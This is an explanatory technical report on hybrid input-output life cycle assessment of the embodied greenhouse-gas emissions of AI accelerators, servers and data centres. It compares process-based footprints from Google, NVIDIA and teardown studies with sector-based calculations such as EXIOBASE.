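# Hybrid Input-Output Life Cycle Assessment of AI Computing Hardware and Data Centres

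## What embodied emissions are and why two methods disagree about them

Life cycle assessment is the standard method for estimating a product's environmental effects, from the mining of its raw materials to its disposal. Hybrid input-output life cycle assessment is a variant that combines engineering data on particular production steps with economic statistics on what whole industries buy from one another. Analysts have applied it most often to energy systems. For AI computing hardware, it estimates the greenhouse gases that companies emit in making chips, servers and data centres, before anyone trains or runs a model on them.

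The embodied emissions of hardware are the greenhouse gases that producers release in making it, from the raw materials to the factory gate. The unit is the kilogram of carbon dioxide equivalent (kg CO2e), which converts each gas into the amount of CO2 that would warm the climate as much, usually over a hundred years. Embodied energy is the energy used to make a product over the same supply chain. Embodied energy and emissions are only loosely related, because generating a kilowatt-hour at a coal plant emits far more CO2 than generating one at a hydroelectric dam, and because chip factories also emit greenhouse gases that do not come from burning fuel.

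A cradle-to-gate assessment stops at the factory gate, while a cradle-to-grave assessment continues through use and disposal. The term "embodied" is not always limited to cradle-to-gate emissions. *Life-Cycle Emissions of AI Hardware* (Schneider, Xu and colleagues, 2025), which published the first manufacturing footprint of an accelerator (a chip built for AI computation, together with its attached memory), also counts shipping, disposal and a share of the data centre building as embodied. For the TPU v5p, one of the Google accelerators it assesses, the paper reports 1,101 kg CO2e per chip: 585 for making and shipping the accelerator, 299 for its share of the host server and 218 for the building. Running the chip for six years adds 4,288 kg if Google takes credit for the carbon-free power it buys, and 11,532 kg if it does not. The same embodied emissions are therefore about a fifth of the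 lifetime total with that credit and less than a tenth without it.

GHG Protocol's *Scope 3 Frequently Asked Questions* sets out the three scopes under which companies report their emissions. Scope 1 covers emissions from a company's own operations. Scope 2 covers emissions from generating the electricity, steam, heating and cooling it buys. Scope 3 covers all other emissions in its value chain, upstream and downstream. The scope of an emission depends on who is reporting it. A gas that escapes from a chip factory is Scope 1 for the factory's owner and Scope 3 for the cloud company that later buys the server. The same tonne therefore correctly appears in several companies' reports, which is why GHG Protocol warns against adding Scope 3 totals across companies. Its minimum boundary for purchased goods and capital goods (long-lived equipment and buildings) is all cradle-to-gate emissions, so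 on paper a cloud company has to account for its servers' emissions from mining onward.

### The supply chain of AI hardware

The supply chain for AI hardware begins with silicon, metals and speciality chemicals. A wafer factory, often one of TSMC's in Taiwan, prints the circuits using machines made by firms such as ASML and Applied Materials. The factory's emissions come from electricity, materials and process gases, many of which warm the climate far more than CO2 does, as *Life Cycle Analysis for Emissions of Scientific Computing Centres* (2025) explains. SK hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory, which is a stack of memory dies. A packaging plant then mounts the processor and memory side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon wiring described in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer*. Contract manufacturers such as Hon Hai and Wistron assemble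 the finished systems, according to *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026). *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) identifies server assembly as the hardest stage to trace, because servers and racks contain thousands of cheaper components from many countries. The final stage is the data centre building and its power and cooling equipment.

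Chips account for only part of the emissions from manufacturing a computing installation. *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026) estimates that manufacturing one section of Jean Zay, a French supercomputer, emitted 2,169 tonnes of CO2e. The compute nodes, with 1,456 Nvidia H100 processors, account for 748 tonnes, about a third. The power chain adds 268 tonnes, and most of the remainder comes from other parts of the installation. The compute nodes' true share may well be higher, because the processor figure is based on an Nvidia footprint with only partial scope.

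### Counting step by step

Process-based assessment adds up the inputs and emissions of individual production steps. In the handbook *Net Energy Analysis*, Bullard, Penner and Pilati (1978) describe how an analyst picks a product and lists the inputs to the plant that made it. The analyst counts fuel and electricity directly, then lists what went into making each of the other inputs, and repeats this back through the supply chain.

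Bullard and colleagues use an invented economy with three sectors: energy, cars, and all other goods. Making one car takes 0.010 British thermal units (Btu) of energy at the car plant. Following three branches of the plant's supply chain adds 0.142 Btu, so an analyst who stops there reports 0.152. The analyst cannot tell from this procedure how much energy the unexplored branches would add. In this example, the full total can be calculated because the handbook lists every coefficient. It is about 0.43 Btu, nearly three times the reported figure. Bullard and colleagues chose the numbers arbitrarily, so the size of the gap is not evidence about real cars, but the example shows that contributions that shrink at each step can still add up to most of the total.

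Analysts of real products have to stop tracing the supply chain at some point. Corlay, Pelcat and colleagues (2026), in *All LCA models are wrong. Are some of them useful?*, point out that a full inventory of an electronic device would include a share of the machines that made it, then a share of the machines that made those machines, without end. Much of the data also sits inside factories, where measurement is expensive and owners guard process details as trade secrets. Every process-based study therefore starts by setting a boundary and a cut-off rule for flows that the analyst expects to be negligible. Besides these deliberate omissions, studies leave out inputs that the analyst never knew about. Hagenaars, Heijungs and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid LCA for sustainable transitions*, name research and development and services as common examples.

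Truncation error is the emissions an assessment misses by leaving out part of the supply chain. Lenzen (2000), in *Errors in Conventional and Input-Output-based Life-Cycle Inventories*, locates it in the "higher-order upstream stages" of production, the suppliers' suppliers. An assessor studying popcorn, for example, will think of the corn, the energy and the popping machine. Pomponi and Lenzen (2018), in *Hybrid life cycle assessment (LCA) will likely yield more accurate results*, add that a popcorn maker also pays for insurance, printing, advertising signs, cleaning and building repairs, and that each of those suppliers has its own suppliers. Leaving them out lowers the estimate, and Hagenaars and colleagues cite a range of 20 to 50 per cent for this reduction.

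### Counting by sector

Input-output analysis starts from the whole economy. Statistical offices compile input-output tables, which record what each sector buys from every other sector in a year. Each column shows how much a sector spends on steel, electricity, insurance and other inputs to produce one dollar of output. Once the analyst assigns emissions to each sector, a single calculation covers every round of purchases, with no cutoff. The result is a multiplier, which gives a sector's emissions per unit of money of output, including those from its whole supply chain. For the popcorn maker, this includes emissions from its insurance and from heating the insurer's offices.

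The worked example in the 1978 handbook is a computer that cost $1 million in 1970. In the American table for 1967, the sector for "computing and related machines" required 47,116 Btu of energy per dollar of output, including the energy used by its suppliers. Multiplying the price by this figure, after a small correction for inflation, gives 46.6 billion Btu, or roughly 13.7 gigawatt-hours, without tracing each supplier separately. Bullard and colleagues then treat the 6 per cent of the price that went to wholesalers and retailers as trade instead of manufacturing, which lowers the result only slightly, to 45.9 billion Btu. They note that the change is small by luck, because trade happened to use about as much energy per dollar as computer manufacturing did.

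An input-output table assigns every machine in a sector the same energy per dollar, whatever is inside it. This leads to aggregation error, the error made by giving a product the average of a sector that also makes very different products. In the handbook's example, pressure cookers and aluminium tools both fell into the American sector for aluminium castings, so a dollar's worth of either was assigned the same embodied energy. More detailed tables only partly solve this. The American table with 405 sectors is among the most detailed in existence, but Hagenaars and colleagues observe that it still groups steam, gas, hydraulic and wind turbines together. Such an average may be too high or too low for any one product, and the table doesn't contain the information needed to tell which.

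Bullard and colleagues stress that process analysis and input-output analysis need the same information in theory and would give the same result if every product had its own row and column in the input-output table. In practice, each method lacks a different part of that information. Truncation lowers a process-based total, while aggregation can raise or lower an input-output total. When an input-output figure for a server is larger than a process-based one, the difference may be due to real supply chain emissions that the process study missed or to a poor match between the server and its sector, and the size of the difference does not show which.

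### Net energy analysis and the first hybrids

The idea of combining the methods came out of the 1970s energy crisis. After the Arab oil embargo of 1973, American policymakers wanted to know whether new energy technologies would deliver more energy than it took to build and run them. A law of December 1974 required the federal energy research agency to analyse this "net energy" when it evaluated proposals. *Net Energy Analysis* (Canfield, 1977), a US General Accounting Office report, found that the agency had made little use of such analysis because officials did not consider the results reliable. Some studies counted only the energy needed to extract, process, convert and transport the fuel. Others also counted workers' commuting and the building of new towns in remote areas. Some analysts worked from process data and others from input-output tables, and their answers varied widely.

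The University of Illinois was one of the agency's contractors. Its Energy Research Group, under Bruce Hannon, Clark Bullard and Robert Herendeen, pioneered the use of input-output tables to trace energy through the American economy. CGMF's *Energy, Growth, and Altruism* (2016) describes this work as the foundation of today's carbon footprints. The 1978 handbook, which grew out of this research community, calls the combination of process analysis and input-output tables "hybrid analysis", and its advice on choosing a method is still useful. Input-output tables suit broad, nationwide questions and any product that is typical of its sector. Process analysis suits a specific product whose physical flows are easy to follow. Hybrid analysis suits large, unusual things that no sector represents. The analyst does the first step or two by hand, uses the input-output table for the typical inputs,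 and keeps tracing only the atypical ones.

Bullard and colleagues demonstrate this on a prototype coal-fired power plant that cost $88 million. They aimed to estimate the energy needed to build it with an error of at most 10 per cent, and with as little work as possible.

| What the analyst knows | Energy to build the plant (trillion Btu) | Error bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost only | 6.04 | +114%, −65% |
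| The largest purchases, by sector | 6.78 | +53%, −30% |
| All significant purchases from eleven relevant sectors | 7.19 | +15%, −13% |
| The same, with a firmer figure for structural steel | 7.19 | +8%, −7% |
| Every line of the budget | 7.36 | ±7% |

A firmer figure for spending on structural steel was enough to meet the target, and itemising the entire budget afterwards gained almost nothing. This is the practical case for hybrid assessment, which directs effort to the few inputs that matter. A data centre is similarly expensive and made of purchases from many industries. However, the bounds are too narrow because they cover uncertainty in the budget and in the sector averages but not changes in technology after the table's base year, which Bullard and colleagues discuss and then neglect. Leaving out these changes is probably tolerable for structural steel but much harder to defend for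 chips.

The handbook also says that the combination eliminates truncation error. Nielsen's *Input/Output analysis*, a review for the Danish Environmental Protection Agency, is more cautious and says that the error shrinks but remains if the analyst's list of inputs is incomplete. An input-output table can fill in the supply chain behind each listed item, but not behind one the analyst forgot. In the power plant example, the total cost was known, so anything the consultant failed to list was counted under "miscellaneous". An analyst who works only from a server's bill of materials, the full list of its parts, has no such total to account for missing items.

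### What EXIOBASE is

Input-output tables have since become global. *EXIOBASE 3* (EXIOBASE consortium, 2026) is a multi-regional input-output table, which links 44 countries and five rest-of-the-world regions through trade and includes environmental data. Multiplying the price of a server by an EXIOBASE multiplier gives a spend-based estimate, which is plain input-output analysis. The assessment becomes hybrid only when someone adds process data, for instance by modelling the wafer factory step by step and using the table for the services the factory buys. "Hybrid" means something else in the title *EXIOBASE HYBRID v3*, where it refers to the table's mixed units: mass for physical goods, terajoules for energy and millions of euros for services.

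Hagenaars and colleagues reviewed 114 hybrid studies from 2016 to 2022 and found that many used oversimplified or poorly documented procedures. Researchers also disagree about whether combining the data necessarily improves accuracy. Yang and colleagues argued in 2017, using an invented five-sector economy, that grouping unlike products together (aggregation error) can reduce accuracy more than leaving out part of the supply chain (truncation error). Pomponi and Lenzen accept the mathematics but reply that the invented economy was much less interconnected than real ones, which kept the truncation error small, and that it merged crops with very different emissions, which made the aggregation error large.

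Both sides of this disagreement can point to AI hardware for support. Its supply chain is long and densely interlinked, so a process-based study can miss many of the emissions. An accelerator is also unlike the average electronic product, so a sector-wide multiplier can hide large differences between the two. The question is whether combining process and input-output data gives a figure for AI hardware that is both more complete and more accurate, or only larger.

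## Setting the boundary and building the process inventory

A hybrid assessment starts with the process inventory, because the analyst has to know where its gaps are before filling them with input-output data. The analyst first chooses a unit, and this choice alone can change the result severalfold. For AI hardware, the unit could be one accelerator, one server, a megawatt of data centre capacity, a training run or everything a company bought in a year.

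The footprint of each accelerator in the French supercomputer Jean Zay depends on how much of the surrounding equipment is counted. *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* estimates 164 kg CO2e for each H100 accelerator and 1,400 kg for the host server that holds four of them. Adding a quarter of the host brings the figure per accelerator to 514 kg. Adding a share of the storage, power and cooling equipment brings it to about 1,490 kg, nine times the figure for the accelerator alone, and all of this equipment is visible in the machine room. *Green500* (2026), a study of a cluster called Kuma, uses a different database and estimates 387.2 tonnes for 320 H100s, or 1,210 kg each. That total covers the host servers, network, storage and spare parts but leaves out the building and its cooling.

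### Charging hardware to a training run

To charge part of a cluster's embodied emissions to one job, the analyst divides them by the useful work the hardware will do in its life and multiplies by the work the job needs. Falk, Ekchajzer and colleagues (2025), in *More than Carbon*, a study of Nvidia's A100 accelerator, write this as three steps:

- active GPU-hours = service life in hours × share of the time in use
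- emissions per active GPU-hour = emissions of the GPU ÷ active GPU-hours
- emissions charged to the run = emissions per active GPU-hour × GPU-hours of the run

The study assumes that the Kuma cluster runs constantly for six years, which is 52,560 hours, or 16.8 million GPU-hours across the cluster. Dividing the 387.2 tonnes of hardware emissions by that total gives 23.0 g CO2e per GPU-hour, so a training run of one million GPU-hours accounts for 23 tonnes. Electricity for the same GPU-hour emits between about 40 and 500 g, depending on the grid. *Green500* concludes that the hardware adds 10 to 60 per cent to the emissions from use, although 23 g is nearer 5 per cent of 500 g.

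Assuming six years without an idle hour is generous. If the GPUs are idle half the time, the rate doubles to 46 g, because the formula spreads manufacturing emissions over working hours only. Falk and colleagues also assume full use, reasoning that schedulers keep training clusters busy, but they give the A100 only three years. If Kuma lasted three years and was idle half the time, its rate would be 92 g and the same training run's share would rise to 92 tonnes, even though the emissions from making the hardware would be the same.

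Schneider and colleagues at Google divide embodied emissions by the number of floating-point operations (basic arithmetic on decimal numbers) that the chips actually perform, rather than by hours. They report 79 g per 10^18 operations for the TPU v4 and 58 g for the v5p. Training GPT-3 took about 3.14 × 10^23 operations, so at these rates it would account for roughly 25 tonnes of embodied emissions on the TPU v4 or 18 tonnes on the v5p.

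NVIDIA publishes a similar measure, but its figures are not directly comparable with Google's. It reports 0.66 g for its board of eight H100s and 0.50 g for the newer B200 board. These are around a hundred times lower than Google's figure for the v5p, and much of the gap comes from how the two companies define the measure. NVIDIA's figures can be reproduced almost exactly by assuming that each board runs at its advertised peak for four years without a pause. That peak also counts multiplications by zero that the chip skips. Google counts only operations performed, and it includes the host server and a share of the building.

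Equipment in a data centre also wears out at different speeds. The Jean Zay assessment assumes lifetimes of 10 years for compute nodes, 9 for storage, 20 for cooling and 25 for the power chain. Cooling makes up 28 per cent of the embodied total, but only about 17 per cent of the yearly total once each component's impact is divided by its lifetime. Ten years is long for compute nodes, and the assessment justifies it by the re-use of the GPUs and memory.

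Manufacturing emissions can go uncounted when hardware is re-used. *DumpsterCluster* (2026), which runs language models on second-hand GPUs, counts no emissions from making them because their first owner has already "spent" those emissions. This is consistent only if the first owner counted the full amount. If the first owner spreads a server's manufacturing emissions evenly over ten years but sells it after six, and the buyer counts none, four-tenths of those emissions are left out of both owners' accounts.

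Company accounts do not spread embodied emissions over the life of the equipment or building. Under the GHG Protocol's corporate standard, a company reports all of a server's embodied emissions in the year it buys it, even though that year is only about a sixth of the server's life and a twentieth of the building's. A company that buys more machines every year therefore reports a larger share of emissions from hardware than its machines have over their lifetimes. Schneider and colleagues give this as the main reason why hardware manufacturing was about 32 per cent of Google's reported emissions in 2023 but only about 25 per cent of the lifetime emissions of its AI machines. The corporate figure also includes consumer devices.

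### From die area to kilograms

Chipmakers print many copies of a circuit on a disc of silicon, the wafer, and cut it into dies. Six numbers give a first estimate for one die. *Life Cycle Analysis for Emissions of Scientific Computing Centres* uses a model with these inputs from Boavizta, a group that publishes open tools for estimating the footprint of computing. In simplified form:

C = A × (E × I + G + M) ÷ Y

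C is the embodied emissions of one working die, and A is its area in square centimetres. E is the electricity the factory uses per square centimetre, and I is the emissions per kilowatt-hour of that electricity. G is the process gases that escape, in kg CO2e per square centimetre, and M is the emissions from producing the materials. Y is the yield, the share of dies that work. Dividing by Y assigns the emissions of discarded dies to the working ones.

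In an example with invented round numbers, making a die uses 2.5 kWh of electricity per square centimetre, at 0.5 kg per kWh. Gases add 0.25 kg per square centimetre and materials add 0.5 kg, which brings the total to 2 kg per square centimetre. A large die of 8 square centimetres would come to 16 kg if every die worked.

Not every die works, and large dies fail more often because each has more area for a defect to land on. A common formula for this is Murphy's model:

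Y = ((1 − e^(−A × D)) ÷ (A × D))²

D is the number of defects per square centimetre. *Embodied Emissions of 2.5D and 3D Scaling in Chipletized GPUs* (Watson, Singh and colleagues, 2026) assumes a density of 0.1. At that density, fewer than half of the 8-square-centimetre dies work, and the footprint of a working die rises from 16 to about 34 kg. Four dies of 2 square centimetres each would provide the same area of silicon for about 19 kg. This is one reason designers split processors into smaller "chiplets", though joining them has its own losses. Cleaner electricity also helps, but halving I in this example cuts the footprint by less than a third, because the emissions from gases and materials don't change.

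*DumpsterCluster* uses a shorter version that replaces the whole bracket with one factor for carbon per area. The factor for the B200's manufacturing technology is not public, so the estimate uses the one for the closest technology with data. The factors also do not separate out the emissions from sourcing raw materials. This method is reasonable for comparing generations of GPU, but it is a poor base for a hybrid assessment because an analyst can't tell whether the factor already includes the materials or whether to add them.

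### imec's virtual factory

E, G and M are hard to obtain because factories keep their recipes secret. Google, NVIDIA and Watson's team all use imec.netzero, a model from imec, a microelectronics research centre in Belgium. Imec's engineers start with the sequence of process steps for a given chip technology, the recipe for each step and data on the machine that performs it. From these they build a virtual high-volume factory and calculate what it would consume and emit. The user then sets the die size, the yield, the electricity mix and the share of fluorinated gases that the factory destroys before they escape.

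The result is a model of a factory, so its accuracy depends on how closely imec's recipes match those at TSMC or SK hynix. Google combined the model with its own chip designs and supplier data. NVIDIA's *Product Carbon Footprint (PCF) Summary for HGX H100* relies on the public version of the model.

Watson and colleagues at imec applied the model to a GPU resembling AMD's MI300X. It has eight compute dies on top of four larger input/output dies, surrounded by eight stacks of memory. Each stack has twelve memory dies on a logic die. The memory dies account for 53 per cent of the GPU's embodied emissions and all the logic dies together for 28 per cent.

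The simple formula leaves out packaging losses, which they estimate by assuming that each die has a 99 per cent chance of surviving attachment. A memory stack has thirteen dies, so only 0.99^13, or 87.8 per cent, of the stacks work. The finished GPU has twelve sub-assemblies on its interposer, so 0.99^12, or 88.6 per cent, of the packages work. A failure at either stage destroys every good die inside. Because the two yields multiply, each memory die in a working GPU carries about 29 per cent more emissions than a good die fresh from the wafer.

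They then doubled the compute units and the memory in two ways. Placing the extra dies side by side raised embodied emissions by 141 per cent, while stacking more of them vertically raised emissions by 89 per cent, although the two designs have the same peak speed and memory capacity. Doubling the original footprint would therefore underestimate emissions by about a sixth for the side-by-side design and overestimate them slightly for the stacked one. Their calculation leaves out the extra thinning of the memory dies and some losses that larger packages may suffer, such as those from warping.

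### NVIDIA's boards

A bare GPU package still needs a circuit board, power regulation, a heat sink and assembly. NVIDIA commissioned cradle-to-gate footprints, with third-party review, for two of its HGX boards. Each board holds eight GPUs and the switch chips that connect them.

| | H100 board (kg CO2e) | B200 board (kg CO2e) |
|---|---|---|
| High-bandwidth memory | 546 | 1,123 |
| Processors and other chips | 332 | 643 |
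| Cooling parts | 230 | 267 |
| Assembly | about 113 | about 127 |
| Total | 1,312 | 2,274 |
| Total per GPU | 164 | 284 |

The newer board has a 73 per cent larger footprint than the older one. NVIDIA advertises a 24 per cent reduction in embodied emissions, but that reduction is per operation at peak speed. Anyone estimating the emissions of a shipment of boards needs the footprint per board.

Memory accounts for more than half of the increase. The B200 board has 1,440 gigabytes of memory, up from 640, although the memory footprint per gigabyte fell from 0.85 to 0.78 kg. The circuit boards themselves account for only about 1 per cent of either total. Cooling parts contribute far more, even without counting the data centre's cold-water pipes and chillers.

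NVIDIA collected supplier data for components that make up over 90 per cent of the B200 board's 32 kg. Weight is an odd measure of coverage for this product, because heat sinks are heavy while the memory stacks that cause half the emissions weigh very little. NVIDIA lists GPU and networking chips, cooling parts, circuit boards and "key ICs" as the parts with supplier data. Memory isn't on the list, unless it is included in "key ICs".

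NVIDIA and Watson's team both find memory to be the largest item, at somewhere between 42 and 53 per cent. These results are not independent, because both used imec's model. If imec has the memory process wrong, both results are wrong.

### Google's TPU machines

Google had more access to its own data than any outside analyst would. Schneider and colleagues used one AI computer as their unit, meaning a host server and the trays of TPUs attached to it. They began with bills of materials, dismantled some trays to check that the lists were complete, and asked suppliers for die sizes, yields, gas abatement and the region of production. imec supplied the wafer processing data. The commercial databases Sphera and ecoinvent supplied most of the remaining data, such as those for metals and energy.

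For the TPU v5e, the steps are:

1. A tray of four TPUs comes to 747 kg CO2e, and the host tray to 782 kg.
2. A machine has two TPU trays and one host, so manufacturing comes to 2,277 kg.
3. Transport adds 471 kg, because the TPU trays and the host's chips and circuit boards cross the ocean by air.
4. Dividing by eight TPUs gives about 344 kg each.
5. A share of the data centre building adds 59 kg, for a total of 402 kg after rounding.

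Across five generations, the totals range from 386 kg for the v4i to 1,101 kg for the v5p, and the host server accounts for a large part of them. Manufacturing emissions per chip nearly doubled from the v5e to the v6e, mainly because Google tripled the ordinary memory in the host from 512 to 1,536 gigabytes. Counting only the accelerator would have missed most of that increase. Schneider and colleagues leave out racks, shelves, network equipment and any separate storage or computing that supports the machines.

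The Google and NVIDIA results are hard to reconcile. TPU chips and their cooling make up about 62 per cent of a v5e tray's footprint, or 116 kg per TPU. The corresponding parts of the H100 board (memory, chips and cooling) come to 139 kg per GPU. The H100 is much faster and has 80 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, five times the v5e's 16, yet the emissions from these parts are apparently only a fifth higher. Google may have less efficient suppliers, heavier cooling hardware or a newer version of imec's model. Neither company publishes the inputs needed to check these explanations, so differences of this size between their results are best treated as noise.

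Older figures are less reliable. Schneider and colleagues cite a review of six public server assessments whose results range from 423 to 15,593 kg. They also trace a widely copied GPU figure of 150 kg to a source that called the number arbitrary.

### Taking an A100 apart

Falk and colleagues had no access to a manufacturer's files, so they dismantled an A100 with 40 gigabytes of memory into its casing, heat sink, circuit board, power modules and GPU chip. To find the size of the dies inside the power modules and the largest other chips, they dissolved the packaging in hot sulphuric acid and measured the dies with a caliper. They then ground up the main parts, burned off the plastic at 500°C, dissolved the remains and measured which elements they contained. Finally, they scaled up the amount of each element to account for material lost in production, assuming smaller losses for expensive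 elements.

*The ultimate carbon cost of a ChatGPT query* (2026) puts the emissions from making the GPU card at 0.0054 kg CO2e per hour over three years, or about 142 kg in total. The GPU chip and its memory account for 82 per cent of the card's manufacturing emissions.

The elemental analysis changed the carbon estimate only modestly, but it raised the estimate for depletion of minerals and metals by a third. This is expected, because most of a chip's emissions come from electricity and gases that leave no trace in the product. For carbon, the useful result of the teardown is the die area, which Falk and colleagues multiply by factors per square centimetre from Negaoctet, a proprietary database. The elemental analysis is more useful for impacts that a carbon footprint does not measure. For example, the heat sink, which is 98 per cent copper, causes 91 per cent of the cancer-related toxicity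 of making the card.

The A100 study and the H100 footprint give similar totals, 142 and 164 kg, and both cover only the card or board. A run of a million GPU-hours accounts for about 5 tonnes at the card-only rate of 5.4 g per hour, compared with 23 tonnes at Kuma's rate. The hardware differs, and Kuma's rate assumes twice the service life, which narrows the gap.

### The building, per megawatt

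A study of embodied emissions should include the building, which accounts for 15 to 20 per cent of Google's embodied emissions. Studies often treat the building as minor. *Expert Assessment* (2025) notes that construction is under 5 per cent of total emissions in Google's study and under 1 per cent in an assessment by the French company Mistral AI, but these totals include emissions from the electricity used to run the machines.

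The natural unit for a building is the megawatt, since operators size power and cooling equipment by the load it has to carry. *Life Cycle Analysis for Emissions of Scientific Computing Centres* uses 1,829 tonnes CO2e for constructing a 1 MW facility, rising to 2,400 tonnes after twenty years as worn-out equipment is replaced. Floor area is also common, and *Expert Assessment* cites a baseline of 439 kg per square metre for the structure and outer shell of a theoretical data centre. Converting between the two units requires knowing the facility's power per square metre, and the shell figure excludes transformers, batteries and chillers. At Jean Zay, the power chain and cooling for the H100 section come to 880 tonnes, more than the compute nodes. The power and cooling figures are less certain than they look, because the assessors carried them over unchanged from a 2020 baseline.

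Google measured an average draw of 2,176 watts for a v5p machine, so one megawatt can run about 460 of them. Manufacturing and transporting these machines emits roughly 1,600 tonnes. The v5e machines are smaller, so a megawatt runs more of them, and their total is about 2,300 tonnes. The facility and its first set of machines therefore have similar embodied emissions. Because the machines last six years and the facility twenty, the machines account for between 270 and 390 tonnes per year and the facility for about 120.

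The comparison is uneven because operators build for peak load, so a megawatt of capacity supports fewer machines than a megawatt of average draw. Google's own allocation implies about 1,300 tonnes of construction per megawatt of average draw, which is lower than the 1,829 tonnes above, although Schneider and colleagues describe their building estimate as rough.

To estimate the footprint of a worldwide build-out, the analyst multiplies these rates by its average power draw. The machines for each gigawatt have an embodied footprint of 1.6 to 2.3 million tonnes CO2e, and the same again every six years if operators replace them like for like. Over a facility's twenty years, the machines total 5 to 8 million tonnes, compared with about 2.4 million for a gigawatt facility and its upkeep. The like-for-like assumption is the weak point, because each generation has a different footprint and the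 analyst has to guess what operators will install in the 2030s.

Embodied emissions make up a larger share of the total when the grid is cleaner. Allianz's *Code, carbon, kilowatts* projects that they would approach half of AI's total footprint by 2030 if the power sector decarbonises quickly. Schneider and colleagues estimate that running a TPU v6e would cause only about 40 per cent of its lifetime emissions if clean power generated locally covered 90 per cent of Google's consumption hour by hour. In that case, a given percentage error in the embodied figure would change the total more than the same percentage error in the electricity figure.

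### What each boundary leaves out

| Study | Unit | Embodied emissions | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schneider and colleagues | One TPU, with its share of host and building | 386–1,101 kg | Racks, network, separate storage and computing |
| Falk and colleagues | One A100 card | about 142 kg | Host server, network, storage, building |
| NVIDIA | Board of eight GPUs | 1,312 kg (H100), 2,274 kg (B200) | Host server, external network, storage, delivery, building |
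| Watson and colleagues | One GPU package | Relative values only | Circuit board, cooling parts, server, building |
| *Green500* | Cluster of 320 H100s | 387 tonnes | Building and cooling |
| *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* | Jean Zay's H100 section | 2,169 tonnes | No separate figure for the network or building shell |

Most of the items in the last column are equipment, which an analyst can add from other process studies. For example, the Boavizta-based model sets the embodied emissions of network equipment at 6 per cent of those of the servers. This figure is crude, but it accounts for the missing equipment without economic data.

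The table doesn't show some omissions because they are not physical parts of the hardware. Schneider and colleagues define their scope as "all physical components that make up individual trays". NVIDIA's scope diagram runs from raw materials through chip manufacturing to final assembly, but has no entry for the chip factory's building or machines. Neither inventory includes chip design, maintenance contracts or insurance. The commercial databases include some of the factories and equipment used to produce the metals and energy they describe, so the gap is partly filled, but its remaining size is difficult to judge from outside. Teardowns and bills of materials can't supply what is missing, so this is left to the input-output data, which can reflect these inputs because suppliers recover their costs in the price of the chip.

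## Calculating supply-chain emissions with EXIOBASE and similar tables

Input-output tables record what whole sectors pay for inputs such as design software, insurance and maintenance, and a formula converts these payments into emissions.

### The formula

The calculation starts from a coefficient table called A. Hagenaars and colleagues describe each column as a sector's production recipe: what it buys from every sector, including itself, per euro of output. The calculation also needs s, a row of direct emission intensities: the kilograms of CO2e that each sector releases from its own sites per euro of output. The multipliers are then:

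M = s(I − A)⁻¹

M is a row with one multiplier for each sector. I is the identity matrix, which has ones along its diagonal and zeros elsewhere and acts like the number 1 in matrix multiplication. The exponent −1 means the inverse, the matrix equivalent of dividing by I − A. Economists call (I − A)⁻¹ the Leontief inverse, after Wassily Leontief, who developed input-output analysis. Each column corresponds to one sector and shows how much every sector has to produce in total for that sector to deliver one euro of goods to a final buyer.

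A sector's multiplier equals its direct emissions per unit of output, plus the sum of each input it buys per unit of output times that input's multiplier. In symbols this is M = s + MA, and solving for M gives the formula above.

An invented economy with two sectors shows how this works:

| Per euro of output | Electronics | Power and materials |
|---|---|---|
| Buys from electronics (€) | 0.20 | 0.05 |
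| Buys from power and materials (€) | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Direct emissions (kg CO2e) | 0.05 | 1.00 |

The first two rows are A and the last is s. With m₁ for the electronics multiplier and m₂ for power and materials, the rule gives two equations:

- m₁ = 0.05 + 0.20 m₁ + 0.15 m₂
- m₂ = 1.00 + 0.05 m₁ + 0.30 m₂

The solution is a multiplier of about 0.335 kg CO2e per euro for electronics and 1.452 for power and materials. The electronics multiplier is nearly seven times the sector's direct emissions per euro. To deliver one euro of electronics, the economy has to produce 1.27 euros of electronics and 0.27 euros of power and materials. Producing the power and materials causes 81 per cent of the emissions.

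The inverse is also a shortcut for adding up endless rounds of purchases, because (I − A)⁻¹ = I + A + A² + A³ and so on. Each extra term takes the count one step further back in the supply chain:

| What the analyst counts | kg CO2e per euro of electronics | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| The producer only | 0.050 | 15% |
| Plus direct suppliers | 0.210 | 63% |
| Plus their suppliers | 0.287 | 86% |
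| Plus one more round | 0.318 | 95% |
| Every round | 0.335 | 100% |

A process-based study that traced this supply chain perfectly for two steps and then stopped would have a truncation error of 14 per cent. The error depends heavily on how much the sectors buy from one another. In this example, each sector spends only 35 cents of every euro on inputs. Doubling every coefficient in A would raise the electronics multiplier to 1.52, and the same two steps would then capture only 45 per cent of it. Pomponi and Lenzen object to the invented five-sector economy because of this effect.

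### From emissions to energy

Replacing the emissions in s with energy use gives embodied energy. If electronics directly used 0.4 megajoules per euro, and power and materials used 12 (also invented figures), one euro of electronics would embody about 3.8 megajoules.

The analyst has to avoid counting the same energy twice. If a power station burns 10 megajoules of coal to generate 4 megajoules of electricity for a chip factory, entering the coal under the power station and the electricity under the factory gives 14 megajoules, although only 10 entered the economy. This double counting does not arise for emissions, because the power station releases the CO2 and the factory's use of the electricity releases no more.

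Energy is easy to double-count with EXIOBASE because its energy accounts cover around 60 products, some primary (such as coal) and some secondary (such as electricity). The EXIOBASE consortium separates gross energy supply from "emission-relevant" use, which is the part that causes combustion emissions. An analyst should use the account that fits the question and not add the accounts together.

### How EXIOBASE is built

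EXIOBASE applies the same formula to 200 products in 49 countries and regions. Its matrix A therefore has 9,800 rows and columns, or about 96 million coefficients. Electronics made in Taiwan and in South Korea have separate columns and so separate multipliers. Malaysia, Singapore and Vietnam, which all package chips, share the columns of a region covering the rest of Asia.

The EXIOBASE consortium estimates the database's 96 million coefficients from the top down, because no statistical office collects them. It starts with United Nations figures for each country's total production, imports and exports, then divides these totals among industries and products using national accounts and more detailed sources, such as the International Energy Agency's energy balances. It uses trade statistics to determine which countries sell to which. It estimates each industry's mix of inputs from national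 supply and use tables, which record what each industry makes and buys, and interpolates for years in which a country has no table.

These sources contradict one another, so an algorithm adjusts the figures until they balance, changing the initial estimates as little as possible. The results differ from official national statistics, and statistical agencies are reluctant to endorse them. In their presentation *EXIOBASE*, the database's developers Stadler, Wood and colleagues (2025) summarise the agencies' complaint as "These aren't our numbers anymore".

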